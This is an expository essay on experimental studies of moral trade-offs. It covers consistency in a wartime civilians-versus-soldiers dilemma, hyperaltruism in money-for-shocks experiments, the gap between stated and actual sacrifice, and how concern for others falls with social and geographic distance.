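The money experiments mostly pit self-interest against concern for someone else, though Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added choices involving three people to separate this trade-off from how people weigh others against each other. Many moral conflicts are between two groups of other people, and the usual thought experiments about them allow only extreme answers. In a trolley problem, for example, one either kills one person to save five or lets the five die.

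Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, designed a wartime dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win its long war with country B. If A fights only B's army, the war will drag on and many soldiers will die, about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die but B will surrender sooner. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if A doesn't bomb, and enough bombing to save them all kills 4 million civilians. Participants can choose either extreme or one of three compromises, such as one in which 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers die.

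The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016 and asked which option they felt was morally right. Each participant judged 21 scenarios, in which the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen of the scenarios had at least one intermediate option. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Everyone judged the 21 scenarios again in a second version, where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

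Bombing as heavily as possible saved the most lives overall in every scenario, but 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once in one of their two frames. These choices were rarely accidental clicks. In each frame, 85 percent of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and they averaged 8.8 compromises.

#### Consistency within a frame

In the basic frame, 71 percent of participants never violated GARP, compared with 77 to 78 percent in the other two. A person could make up to 152 violations, and simulated people who answered at random made a median of 61. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the rate of exchange as participants did on average, but whose choice in each scenario was unrelated to their choices in the others. These simulated people made a median of 45 violations in the basic frame, so responding sensibly to the rate of exchange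 isn't enough to avoid violating GARP.

The headline figures somewhat overstate how consistent the participants were. In the basic frame, about 31 percent of people gave the same extreme answer 21 times, which guarantees passing the consistency test. The answers of people who compromised are more informative. Between 58 and 64 percent of these people had no violations, depending on the frame, and around 90 percent had seven or fewer. For comparison, if perfectly consistent people each made one random slip, only 39 percent of them would still have no violations in the basic frame.

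Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning can't explain this consistency. They say a person relying on reasoning alone would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes, so she would have to fall back on giving the same extreme answer every time. They mention that economists in an earlier GARP study did this to avoid embarrassing violations. They conclude that the mind contains a "moral trade-off system" that works without our awareness. One part weighs the conflicting values, another works out which options are available, and a third picks the option that feels most right.

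Consistent answers are not enough to show that people weigh values against each other. Suppose someone always clicks the middle option and, when there are two middle options, takes the one that saves more soldiers. Her choices would fit a utility function, with no GARP violations in any of the 21 scenarios, because the option she picks always has the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, or ties for it. But she would not have done any weighing or needed to remember her earlier answers.

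Most participants probably didn't always choose the middle option. Someone who did would have compromised in all 15 scenarios with intermediate options, saving between a third and two thirds of the soldiers each time. That share would have shown no clear rise when each civilian death saved more soldiers, whereas the average participant saved many more soldiers when this rate was higher. Still, a simple conscious rule can produce consistent compromises, so passing GARP doesn't show how people reached their judgments.

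This matters for a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose dual-process theory explains moral conflict as a clash between emotional alarm at doing harm and deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits. In earlier work, he and Fiery Cushman suggested that the alarm can't be weighed against other values, and called for a test. The many compromises count strongly against that suggestion. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report Greene's response that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. They answer that he missed their main point, that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are consistent with each other. They are right that a theory in which emotion and reasoning are "integrated" doesn't predict this consistency until someone specifies how the two are integrated. But a dual-process theorist could add a simple rule for compromising,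 and GARP alone would not refute it.

#### The fitted "rightness function"

Guzmán and colleagues use the term "rightness function" for the utility function that they think the trade-off system maximises. They chose the term to avoid confusion with utilitarianism. They averaged the participants' answers to each scenario and found that the averages closely matched the function

*v* = *α*^*q* × *c*^(1 − *q*) + (1 − *α*)^*q* × *s*^(1 − *q*),

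where *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved. The number *α* is the weight on civilians, so 0.5 means equal concern for both groups. The number *q* is smaller the more strongly the answers respond when the rate of exchange changes. It came out close to 0.5 in all three frames. At exactly 0.5, the function becomes √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*), which has the same shape, and the same diminishing returns, as the one for dividing 100 hours between family and strangers.

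The weight on civilians was 0.49 when they had supported the war, 0.61 in the basic frame and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The table shows the percentage of soldiers saved that these fitted values imply.

| Frame | Weight on civilians | 1.5 soldiers saved per civilian killed | 3 soldiers saved | 7 soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war, soldiers conscripted | 0.49 | 61% | 75% | 88% |
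| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers conscripted | 0.61 | 49% | 65% | 81% |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 26% | 40% | 58% |

Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible would save 100 percent of the soldiers in every scenario. With 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, the function for the basic frame implies that about 2.9 million soldiers and 2.0 million civilians survive, roughly a million fewer people than possible. Greater concern for civilians explains only part of this shortfall, since the share of soldiers saved is well below 100 percent even in the top row, where the two groups have almost equal weight. The rest comes from the curve of the function, which makes saving some of each group score higher than saving all of one.

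These averages may not match the choices of anyone in the experiment. If half the participants had spared every civilian and the other half had saved every soldier, the average would have looked like a compromise that nobody chose. Some participants did choose one of these extremes. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36 percent of participants spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios and 10 percent saved every soldier. When the civilians had supported the war, 9 percent spared every civilian and 29 percent saved every soldier.

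It is also unclear why some people always spared the civilians. They may have believed that bombing civilians is forbidden whatever the benefit, or they may have given civilians so much weight that seven soldiers per civilian, the best rate the experiment offered, was not enough.

#### Why consent changed the weights

The weights moved in the direction Guzmán and colleagues had predicted. The researchers reasoned that people who willingly take part in a war should bear at least as much of the harm as people who don't. By this reasoning, a civilian who supported the war has lost some of her claim to protection, and a volunteer has accepted a risk that a conscript has not.

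Individual answers followed the same pattern. Seventy-eight percent of participants answered differently in their two frames, but 69 percent never shifted harm the wrong way (for example, by sacrificing fewer civilians once the civilians had supported the war) across the 21 scenarios. Fewer than 1 percent of simulated people who responded only to the rate of exchange avoided every such shift.

Guzmán and colleagues take the change in weights to show that rightness functions are temporary. The mind builds one for the situation at hand, uses it and lets it fade. But a permanent function could have produced the same answers if it took account of who had consented as well as how many people died, giving a volunteer's life less weight than a conscript's in every war. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because they differ only in what the mind stores between decisions.

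There are also reasons to add consent to the function besides removing an inconsistency. It is reasonable to care about consent, and the researchers predicted the direction of its effect in advance, though nobody predicted the size. The shift from 0.61 to 0.80 is little help in predicting how much weight people would give to the life of a volunteer firefighter, or of a conscript who had come to support the war. A function that covered all such cases would need many more terms, and the war dilemma provides evidence about only two of them.

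### When the question changes the answer

If people's trade-offs are settled, their answers should not depend on how a researcher asks. The conference poster *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) describes this requirement, called procedure invariance, and points out that consumer preferences sometimes violate it. Moral judgments sometimes violate it too, and *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that they can reverse completely from one task to another. It also reports that how prone people are to this depends on how much faith they have in intuition.

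In the experiments in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the weight people gave to a treatment's effectiveness depended on the task. The 500 participants compared pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for the patient's quality of life. Sometimes they chose between the treatments or rated them, and sometimes they did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make the two options equal. They gave effectiveness more weight when matching than when choosing or rating. This wasn't only a difference between groups, because people who did more than one kind of task showed the same pattern.

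People's judgements can also depend on whether they see the alternatives together. Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, and about policies that would let the greater damage happen. When people judged a policy in isolation, their approval of doing harm depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules and on whether they tended to think intuitively or deliberately. When they judged both policies together, the total harm affected their approval, but it made no difference whether the policy did the harm or merely allowed it. The war dilemma always shows all its options together, so its participants may have paid more attention to the number of deaths than if they had read about a single bombing plan.

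These effects are harder to reconcile with a lasting utility function than the effect of consent is. A person can defend giving less protection to civilians who backed a war, but it would be odd to defend caring more about effectiveness because a questionnaire had a blank to fill in. More likely, people often settle their trade-off rates while they answer, and those rates then hold fairly steady as long as the questions keep the same format. GARP experiments keep the format the same, so they are well suited to finding this consistency but would miss most of the inconsistency that appears when the format changes.

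How much money people give also depends on the setting. Andreoni and Miller cite two "double-blind" dictator games, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. People gave away an average of 9.2 percent in one and 15 percent in the other, compared with about 23 percent in Andreoni and Miller's own experiment, although the recipients presumably needed the money no less. Deb and colleagues describe field experiments in which donors to a public radio station moved their gifts towards the amount they heard someone else had given.

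Utility functions could fit these results if they also included the value people place on being seen to be generous and on giving about as much as others. But part of what had looked like concern for the recipient would then be concern for one's reputation. Andreoni and Miller allowed for this. They claimed only that preferences over the two payoffs are well behaved in a given setting, and left it to later work to study how anonymity, wording and the rules of the game change those preferences.

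The students' generosity cost them real money, though they had only about $10 at stake. Participants in the war dilemma received $1 for 15 minutes of judging hypothetical deaths, whatever they answered. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments inform behaviour but don't determine it, because fear and temptation also affect what people do. A person might consistently judge that one civilian's life is worth three soldiers' lives and still refuse to give up anything of her own to save any of them.

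## Accepting pain or loss for a stranger

Some psychologists have used electric shocks to study what people will do for a stranger when more than a few dollars is at stake. They offer people money in exchange for pain, and vary who gets each. If people give a stranger's welfare a single weight, that weight should explain their choices in all of these exchanges.

### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, paired people who never learned who their partner was. One member of each pair, the decider, chose alone at a computer between combinations of money and shocks, such as £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10 shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to her in half of the choices and to her partner in the other half.

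The experimenters matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold so that everyone found them mildly painful. They kept the decider's choices secret and carried out one of them at the end. *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, Oxford University's press account of an experiment with 80 pairs, reports that deciders gave up an average of 20p to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent one to the stranger. On average, they wanted 30p to accept an extra shock themselves and 50p to accept one for the stranger.

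Crockett and her colleagues called this pattern hyperaltruism, which means giving up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare oneself the same pain. This was surprising because most theories of altruism, including the psychologist Daniel Batson's work on empathy, assume that people value a stranger's welfare no more than their own.

The researchers summarised each decider's choices with a harm-aversion parameter, *κ* (kappa). In the simplest version of their model, the value of taking the more painful option is

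Δ*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*,

where Δ*m* is the extra money and Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks. The decider is indifferent when the extra money per shock equals *κ*/(1 − *κ*). With money in pounds, a *κ* of 0.2 puts the price of a shock at 25p, and a *κ* of 0.5 puts it at £1. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and as *κ* approaches 1 the price rises without limit. Each decider has one *κ* for her own shocks and another for the stranger's, and she is hyperaltruistic if the second is higher.

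*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports the effect again in the placebo groups of two drug experiments with 89 and 86 volunteers. It was smaller this time, with people paying about 10p more to prevent a stranger's shock than their own. A version of the model that also allowed for loss aversion correctly predicted about 85 percent of all choices.

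These prices were easy to change. In the first experiment, people on a placebo priced a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger. People who had taken a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, priced it at 60p and 73p. In the second experiment, people who had taken levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, showed no clear hyperaltruism. So *κ* describes how someone trades money against pain on a particular day, and it may not be a fixed feature of their values.

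This greater concern for strangers doesn't carry over to other kinds of sacrifice either. At the end of the 2014 experiment, participants could donate some of their winnings to charity, and on average they gave only 20 percent. If the deciders cared twice as much about a stranger as about themselves, they should have given much more.

### Who gets the money and who gets the pain

The decider in these experiments always got the money. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) added conditions in which the stranger got it. The 63 participants, mostly students, accepted or rejected offers that combined up to $2 with a shock of varying strength. The strongest shock was one the participant had rated 8 out of 10 for pain.

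Each participant saw the same 100 offers in four conditions. In the "self" condition, she got both the money and the shock. In "harm-for-other", she got the money and a stranger got the shock. In "harm-for-self", the stranger got the money and she got the shock. In "other", the stranger got both. The stranger was the next participant, who actually received the money and the shocks from a random selection of the accepted offers.

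Participants accepted fewer offers to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own, which is hyperaltruism again. But they accepted the fewest offers when they would bear the pain and the stranger would profit.

The participants were not simply selfish, though. Volz and colleagues report that participants accepted a considerable fraction of the offers in harm-for-self. A purely selfish person would reject all of them, because she would get a shock and nothing else.

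The two kinds of sacrifice also seemed largely unrelated. People's trade-offs between money and pain correlated across the self, other and harm-for-other conditions, so someone who demanded a lot of money per shock in one usually did so in the others. Their trade-offs in the harm-for-self condition correlated with none of these, so a person's willingness to give up money to spare a stranger pain did not help predict whether she would accept pain to earn the stranger money.

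### Why a single welfare weight fails

Let *v* be how much the money in an offer would be worth to the participant if she received it, and let *d* be how bad the shock would be for her. Suppose she weights all of the stranger's gains and losses by *w*, where *w* = 1 means she cares about the stranger as much as about herself. She should then follow the rules in the fourth column.

| Condition | Money goes to | Shock goes to | Accept if | Offers accepted |
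|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Participant | Participant | *v* > *d* | Most |
| Harm-for-other | Participant | Stranger | *v* > *wd* | Fewer |
| Harm-for-self | Stranger | Participant | *wv* > *d* | Fewest |
| Other | Stranger | Stranger | *wv* > *wd* | About as many as harm-for-other |

She would accept an offer with *v* = 10 and *d* = 8 for herself. If she rejects it in harm-for-other, then 8*w* must be at least 10, so *w* is at least 1.25. If she rejects it in harm-for-self, then 10*w* can be at most 8, so *w* is at most 0.8. In general, rejecting an offer she would accept for herself requires a weight above 1 in harm-for-other and below 1 in harm-for-self, so no single weight can produce both results. This is true however quickly the value of money or the badness of pain increases, because the rules depend only on *v* and *d* for that offer.

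This argument treats the group's average as if it were one person's choices, but an average can show a pattern that no individual shows. Suppose two people each accept 80 of the 100 offers in the self condition. One gives the stranger twice the weight she gives herself, and accepts 50 offers in harm-for-other and 95 in harm-for-self. The other gives the stranger half the weight she gives herself, and accepts 95 in harm-for-other and 50 in harm-for-self. Each person applies a single weight to the stranger throughout, yet their average is 72.5 in both conditions, lower than the 80 they accept in the self condition.

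If the real group were a mixture of this kind, the people who did most to spare the stranger would also be the most willing to suffer for the stranger, but Volz and colleagues found no sign of this. Differences in how much people mind shocks could hide the correlation, since people who hate shocks will demand more money whenever they might receive one. But then people's choices in the harm-for-self condition should correlate with their choices in the self condition, and they didn't. With only 63 participants, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation, but a mixture of single weights would be a strained explanation.

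#### Adding a term for causing harm

The obvious repair is to add a second value. Ross, for example, listed not injuring others separately from doing good to them. Suppose the participant gives the stranger's welfare a weight of 0.5 and dislikes causing the stranger's pain, which counts as a further 0.7*d* against shocking him. She then accepts offers in harm-for-other if *v* is more than 1.2*d*, and in harm-for-self if *v* is more than 2*d*. This fits both results, because she is choosier in harm-for-other than in self, and choosiest in harm-for-self.

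This repair conflicts with the results of the fourth condition, "other". There, she would accept an offer only if 0.5*v* is more than 1.2*d*, which means *v* must be more than 2.4*d*. She should therefore accept even fewer offers than in harm-for-self, but the participants accepted more.

Changing the numbers would not solve the problem. In two conditions the stranger got the money, and the only difference was who got the shock. Participants accepted more offers when the stranger got the shock, so they must have minded the stranger's pain less than their own. But in the two conditions where they got the money themselves, they minded the stranger's pain more than their own. A fixed weight on the stranger's pain cannot be both higher and lower than the weight on their own, whether it comes from sympathy, guilt or both.

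For the same reason, uncertainty about the stranger's experience can't be the whole explanation. Crockett and colleagues suggested that people might be cautious because they don't know how badly a shock will affect someone else. But that uncertainty should make them just as cautious when the stranger gets the money.

Adding a term for *profiting* from the stranger's pain does explain the results. Suppose the participant gives the stranger's money a weight of 0.5 and his pain a weight of 0.6, and loses a further 0.6*d* of utility when she shocks him for her own profit. She would then accept offers when *v* is more than *d* in self, 1.2*d* in harm-for-other, 2*d* in harm-for-self and 1.2*d* in other, which matches the order the experiment found. These numbers are invented and others would work as well, but some such term seems necessary.

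People with these preferences could still be maximising a utility function, but the function would have to take account of how the money was obtained as well as adding up separate amounts for each person's money and pain. This explanation can do more than redescribe the results, because other experiments can test it. If people mainly object to profiting from a stranger's pain, hyperaltruism should shrink when there is no profit, or when the money no longer feels like a profit.

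### Profit and pain

*κ* is only the rate of exchange between the stranger's pain and the money, so it can't show whether someone cares more about the pain or less about the money. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a brain-imaging experiment that tried to separate the two. If hyperaltruistic people find a stranger's pain worse than their own, their brain regions that respond to pain should respond more strongly to the stranger's shocks. The researchers found no region that did. Instead, the dorsal striatum, which responds to rewards, reacted less to money earned by shocking a stranger than to money earned by shocking oneself, and this difference was larger in more hyperaltruistic people.

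Brain imaging of this kind is weak evidence by itself, since failing to find a pain-related difference doesn't show that there is none. But it supports the same conclusion as the comparison of Volz and colleagues' four conditions, which doesn't depend on assumptions about the brain.

#### Dividing pain without money

In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) removed the profit. They divided 24 shocks between each participant and an anonymous recipient, then let the participant keep that division or move some of the shocks. On average, the 47 participants left the recipient with 12.16 shocks, almost exactly half. Fifteen of them kept more than half of the shocks for themselves across all their choices.

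Story and colleagues fitted a function that adds the two people's welfare together, with a weight on the recipient's. Each further shock to the same person counts as worse than the one before, which favours dividing the shocks between the two people, just as the square roots in the 100-hour example favour dividing time. The average weight on the recipient's welfare was 1.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.44. This range includes 1, so the participants may have cared about both people's pain equally.

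This is far below the two-to-one ratio in the prices that Crockett's deciders paid to prevent shocks. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect this drop if much of hyperaltruism comes from a reluctance to earn money by hurting someone. The result still shows generosity, and some people in earlier experiments had also taken on pain to relieve someone who appeared to be suffering.

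There is some tension with the Volz experiment, where people seemed to mind the stranger's pain less than their own when the stranger got the money. One possible reason is that participants may have thought the stranger would want to take the pain for the money, and accepted the deal on his behalf.

In Story and colleagues' experiment, the 25 people who also divided money gave the recipient an average weight of 0.81 (interval 0.64 to 0.96). They put less weight on a stranger's money than on their own, although people in the experiment treated the stranger's pain about as seriously as theirs. Story and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar contrast, where people kept 48 percent of the pain of holding a hand in ice water but gave away only 30 percent of their money.

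#### Avoiding a loss instead of making a gain

In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) presented the same profit as either a larger gain or a smaller loss. Eighty students in Beijing made 240 choices each. In the gain version, a student might choose between winning ¥15 with 10 shocks and winning ¥10 with 5 shocks. In the loss version, the matching choice was between losing ¥10 with 10 shocks and losing ¥15 with 5 shocks. In both versions, the more painful option leaves the student ¥5 better off and adds five shocks.

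In the gain version, the students were hyperaltruistic. In the loss version, the difference between their own *κ* and the stranger's was too small to distinguish from zero. The change between the two versions was large and statistically clear. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among 46 men who had taken a placebo.

Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing ¥5 more than one enjoys gaining it, doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. The student's own money was at stake whoever got the shocks, so loss aversion would make her more willing to choose the more painful option in both.

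Zhang and colleagues think the students saw a moral difference between earning money by shocking someone, which looks like harming him, and paying to spare him, which looks more like helping. In the second experiment, participants rated how far each version involved harming or helping, and under placebo they saw more harm in the gain version. The explanation is plausible, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they seem because participants gave them after making their choices. Someone who had gone out of her way to spare the stranger might afterwards be more inclined to describe the task as harming him.

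Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a welfare weight from these choices. A person who cared only about the final amounts of money and pain would have no reason to treat the stranger differently in the two versions. A utility function can distinguish gains from avoided losses, but this is harder to defend than distinguishing profit from a gift. Taking ¥5 to let a stranger suffer five more shocks seems no better when the ¥5 reduces a loss than when it adds a gain.

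Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, restored hyperaltruism in the loss version, but it didn't necessarily make the men kinder. In comments published alongside Zhang and colleagues' article, a reviewer pointed out that the men spared themselves less often after taking it, but didn't spare the stranger more often. Hyperaltruism means giving up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare oneself, so it can increase because people care less about their own pain.

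#### Is sparing someone altruism?

Another reviewer objected to the word "hyperaltruism". In the standard task, the stranger can only be hurt and the decider can only profit, so the reviewer argued that the task measures how willing people are to harm others for gain. On this view, refusing to harm the stranger is no more altruistic than refusing to rob someone, and real altruism would mean accepting shocks for the stranger's benefit. Most people think they have a duty not to hurt strangers, but many see no duty to help them.

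The objection fits the evidence well. People accepted the fewest offers in Volz and colleagues' harm-for-self condition, where accepting meant taking shocks for the stranger's benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about instrumental harm (approving of harm to some for a greater good) were also less hyperaltruistic, but hyperaltruism had no clear relation to scores for impartial concern for everyone.

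The original finding is still just as interesting despite this objection. A person who gives up 40p to spare a stranger a shock that she would accept herself for 20p is putting the stranger first in that choice, even though it is secret and nobody could blame her for choosing otherwise. Her motive is neither self-interest, as economists usually describe it, nor a desire to maximise total welfare, because a utilitarian decider would require the same payment for either person's shock if it were equally bad for both.

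### Saying and doing

These experiments involve real money, so they don't rely on hypothetical choices as questionnaires about moral dilemmas do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive a series of 20 shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 to weaken each shock, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, they could press a button to multiply their remaining money by a random number between 1 and 10, for a maximum of £200. After each decision, they watched what they believed was live video of the volunteer's hand reacting to the shock. It was a recording of shocks given earlier to a member of the research team.

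Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7 percent of those who read the description said they would keep anything, but everyone with real money kept something.

The researchers asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74 percent wrongly thought that participants would cause less harm when the shocks were real.

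The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of real money, because the two groups did different tasks. One group answered a question about the whole £20, while the other made 20 separate decisions and could spend a little each time. In a second experiment, people's answers moved closer to real behaviour as FeldmanHall and colleagues described the imagined situation in more detail. Some of the gap therefore comes from the lack of detail in hypothetical questions.

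The choices people made in FeldmanHall's and Crockett's experiments may be compatible, even though FeldmanHall's participants seem selfish and Crockett's generous. In FeldmanHall's experiment, cancelling a shock cost £1 and the chance to multiply that pound. Participants in Crockett's 2014 experiment gave up an average of 40p to prevent a shock to a stranger. People willing to give up only about that much would have let most of FeldmanHall's shocks go ahead. The comparison is rough because the shocks differed in strength, but it shows why saying that people will pay to spare a stranger is not very informative unless we also say how much.

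Hypothetical choices can still be informative about how differently people treat themselves and a stranger, which *κ* and similar measures depend on. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online experiment that found hyperaltruism with imaginary shocks. Participants chose the less painful option in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would get the shocks, and in 37 percent when they would get the shocks themselves. So people may exaggerate how much they would give up for a stranger but still correctly report that they would rather hurt themselves than the stranger.

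FeldmanHall's two groups are also relevant to the difference between motive and judgment. The people who said they would give up nearly everything may have been reporting what they thought was right, and there is no reason to suppose that the people with real money disagreed. Many of those with real money may have kept it while thinking they should have spent it.

### Larger sacrifices

Researchers could not ethically ask people to make a large sacrifice in a laboratory, but some people make very large ones elsewhere. Yu and colleagues begin their article with Victoria Soto, a teacher at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, who put herself in front of her pupils to protect them from a gunman in 2012. Her pupils were not strangers, but some living kidney donors accept surgery and the permanent loss of an organ to improve the health of a person they have never met.

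A donor like this may be consistent with the finding that people are reluctant to suffer for a stranger's benefit, because the stranger in Volz and colleagues' experiment stood to gain no more than $2 from each shock. Someone who won't accept pain to make a stranger $2 richer might accept a lot to save his life. Story and colleagues' participants, who could reduce the recipient's pain by taking on more themselves, were much more even-handed. A better test of what people will suffer for others would keep the participant's pain the same and vary what it achieves, from a small payment to relief from serious pain.

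Kidney donors are also volunteers, so studying them can show that such motives exist but not how common they are. The average weight a group of students gives to a stranger's welfare can't show this either, because it doesn't reveal how much the students differ.

The strangers in the shock experiments were anonymous but close by. They were in a nearby room or were due to sit in the same chair later, and the participant usually knew exactly what would happen to them. Most opportunities to help strangers are less immediate. In studies of social discounting, people give up less for those who are more socially distant, so the weight on a stranger's welfare measured in the laboratory may be too high for a patient in another country.

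## How concern falls with distance and fails to grow with numbers

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith imagined how a humane European would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed all of China. He would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effects on European trade. Then he would go back to his business and sleep soundly. But if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night.

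Smith then asked whether the man would let a hundred million people die to save his finger, and answered that nobody had ever been wicked enough to consider it. So a man can feel more for his finger than for China and still refuse to sacrifice China to save it. Smith attributed the refusal to conscience, an imagined impartial spectator who reminds each person that he is only one of many, and to the love of what is honourable in one's own character. He thought benevolence was too weak to overcome self-love.

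Smith thought our duty to other people depends on whether we can affect them. If their happiness depends on what we do, he thought we must not prefer the interest of one person to that of many. If we can neither help nor hurt them, he thought we owe them only good wishes. He asked why we should trouble ourselves about "the world in the moon", since our anxiety would make us miserable without doing anyone there any good.

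The philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* in 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. He argued that people in poor countries were no longer out of reach, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy her clothes. By the same principle, it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal.

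Singer granted that we may be more likely to help people nearby, but he denied that this shows we have a stronger duty to help them. He also granted that people were once better placed to help their neighbours than famine victims abroad, until fast transport and relief organisations changed that. He and Smith therefore disagree less than their examples suggest. Smith excused people from worrying about those they cannot help, and Singer argued that very few people are now beyond our help.

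The child in the pond is close by, visible and alone, and there may be nobody else to save her. A famine victim abroad differs in all these ways, and any of them could affect how strongly people are moved to help.

### Measuring social distance

Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin studied social distance in *Social Discounting* (2006). Participants in this kind of experiment imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their dearest friend or relative at number 1 and someone they barely know at number 100. They then choose between $75 for themselves and $75 for, say, the tenth person on the list. The amount for themselves falls in steps, and the amount at which they switch shows how much they would give up for that person to get $75.

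Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, give the formula that fits the median switching points:

*v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*).

Here *N* is the other person's rank on the list, *v* is the amount a participant would give up, *V* is the value of the gift before any discounting, and *k* sets how quickly the value falls. In one earlier data set, *k* was 0.05. If *V* is $75, a typical participant would give up $75/1.5 = $50 for the tenth person to get the money, but only $75/6 = $12.50 for the hundredth. The value falls to half of *V* at rank 1/*k*, which here is 20.

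Many participants preferred that their closest friend or relative, rather than they themselves, receive the $75. Jones and Rachlin therefore got a value between $80 and $90 when they estimated *V* from the data.

We can't learn much from the formula about concern for strangers in other countries. A rank describes how close someone is among the people a participant knows, so a stranger has no clear rank. If we gave the last of the world's eight billion people a rank of eight billion, $75 for that person would be worth about 0.00002 cents to the participant. The students in the dictator games gave anonymous strangers far more than that.

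The rate of decline also differs between people. In *What Makes You Generous?*, a comparison of people in China, *k* was 0.044 for those who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 for those who grew up in cities. The value of a gift would therefore halve at about rank 23 for the rural group and rank 14 for the urban group. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* reports a larger difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, between people high in psychopathy and a comparison group.

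#### Does the pattern hold across countries?

Studies comparing Western and East Asian students conflict on whose generosity falls faster with social distance. Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, list two studies in which Western students discounted faster, two that found no significant difference between Asian and Western participants, and one in which Japanese students discounted faster than Americans. Ishii and Eisen (2018), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, also found faster discounting in Japan than in North America. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* reports that participants in Kenya shared much less than those in China or the United States at every social distance.

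Most of the evidence comes from Americans or university students. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed 43 groups of participants from earlier studies, 40 of which were American, university students or both. They then ran the experiment with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia. Each participant listed the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household and made choices about five of them. The choices had real stakes, worth half a day's to a full day's wage. The Bangladeshi participants chose between amounts of rice because gifts of money might have damaged relationships in the village.

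The American students were much less generous to people further down their lists. The fitted score started at 0.71 for a needy person at the top and fell by about 0.3 by the twentieth person. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, social distance had no clear effect, but participants in both places gave more to people worse off than themselves than to people better off.

The villagers may have found the task confusing. Of those who gave anything, 80 percent in Bangladesh and all in Indonesia switched back and forth between keeping and giving as the amounts changed, for at least one recipient. Tiokhin and colleagues reply that inconsistent participants behaved much like consistent ones, but this is little help in Indonesia, where there were no consistent givers for comparison. A better reply is that need affected giving more than distance did, which should not have happened if people had been answering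 at random.

The result shows that human generosity does not always fall steadily from close friends to more distant ones. It doesn't show that these villagers cared equally about everyone, since the main comparison included only people among the 20 closest to them outside their household. In Bangladesh, giving was also low at every rank.

### Distance in space and in time

Physical distance usually goes with social distance, but not always. A daughter who moves to Australia stays near the top of her mother's list, while a stranger in the next flat may not be on it. Locey and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people can express social distance in terms of physical distance, but this doesn't show that physical distance by itself reduces concern.

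A variation on Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a pond can help separate the effect of nationality from that of distance. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge 10 percent of their income, quotes the video-maker Ali Abdaal's version, in which the child is drowning just across a national border. Abdaal expects we would step over the border and save her. If he is right, nationality matters little when the child is in front of us. He finds it much less obvious that people would give up the price of a phone for a child they cannot see.

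Nationality does matter when the recipients are not in front of us. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or the local equivalent, between two people with the same standard of living, and could not keep any of it. In one question, one person was from the respondent's own country and the other was from anywhere in the world. On average, respondents favoured the compatriot by a relatively large margin.

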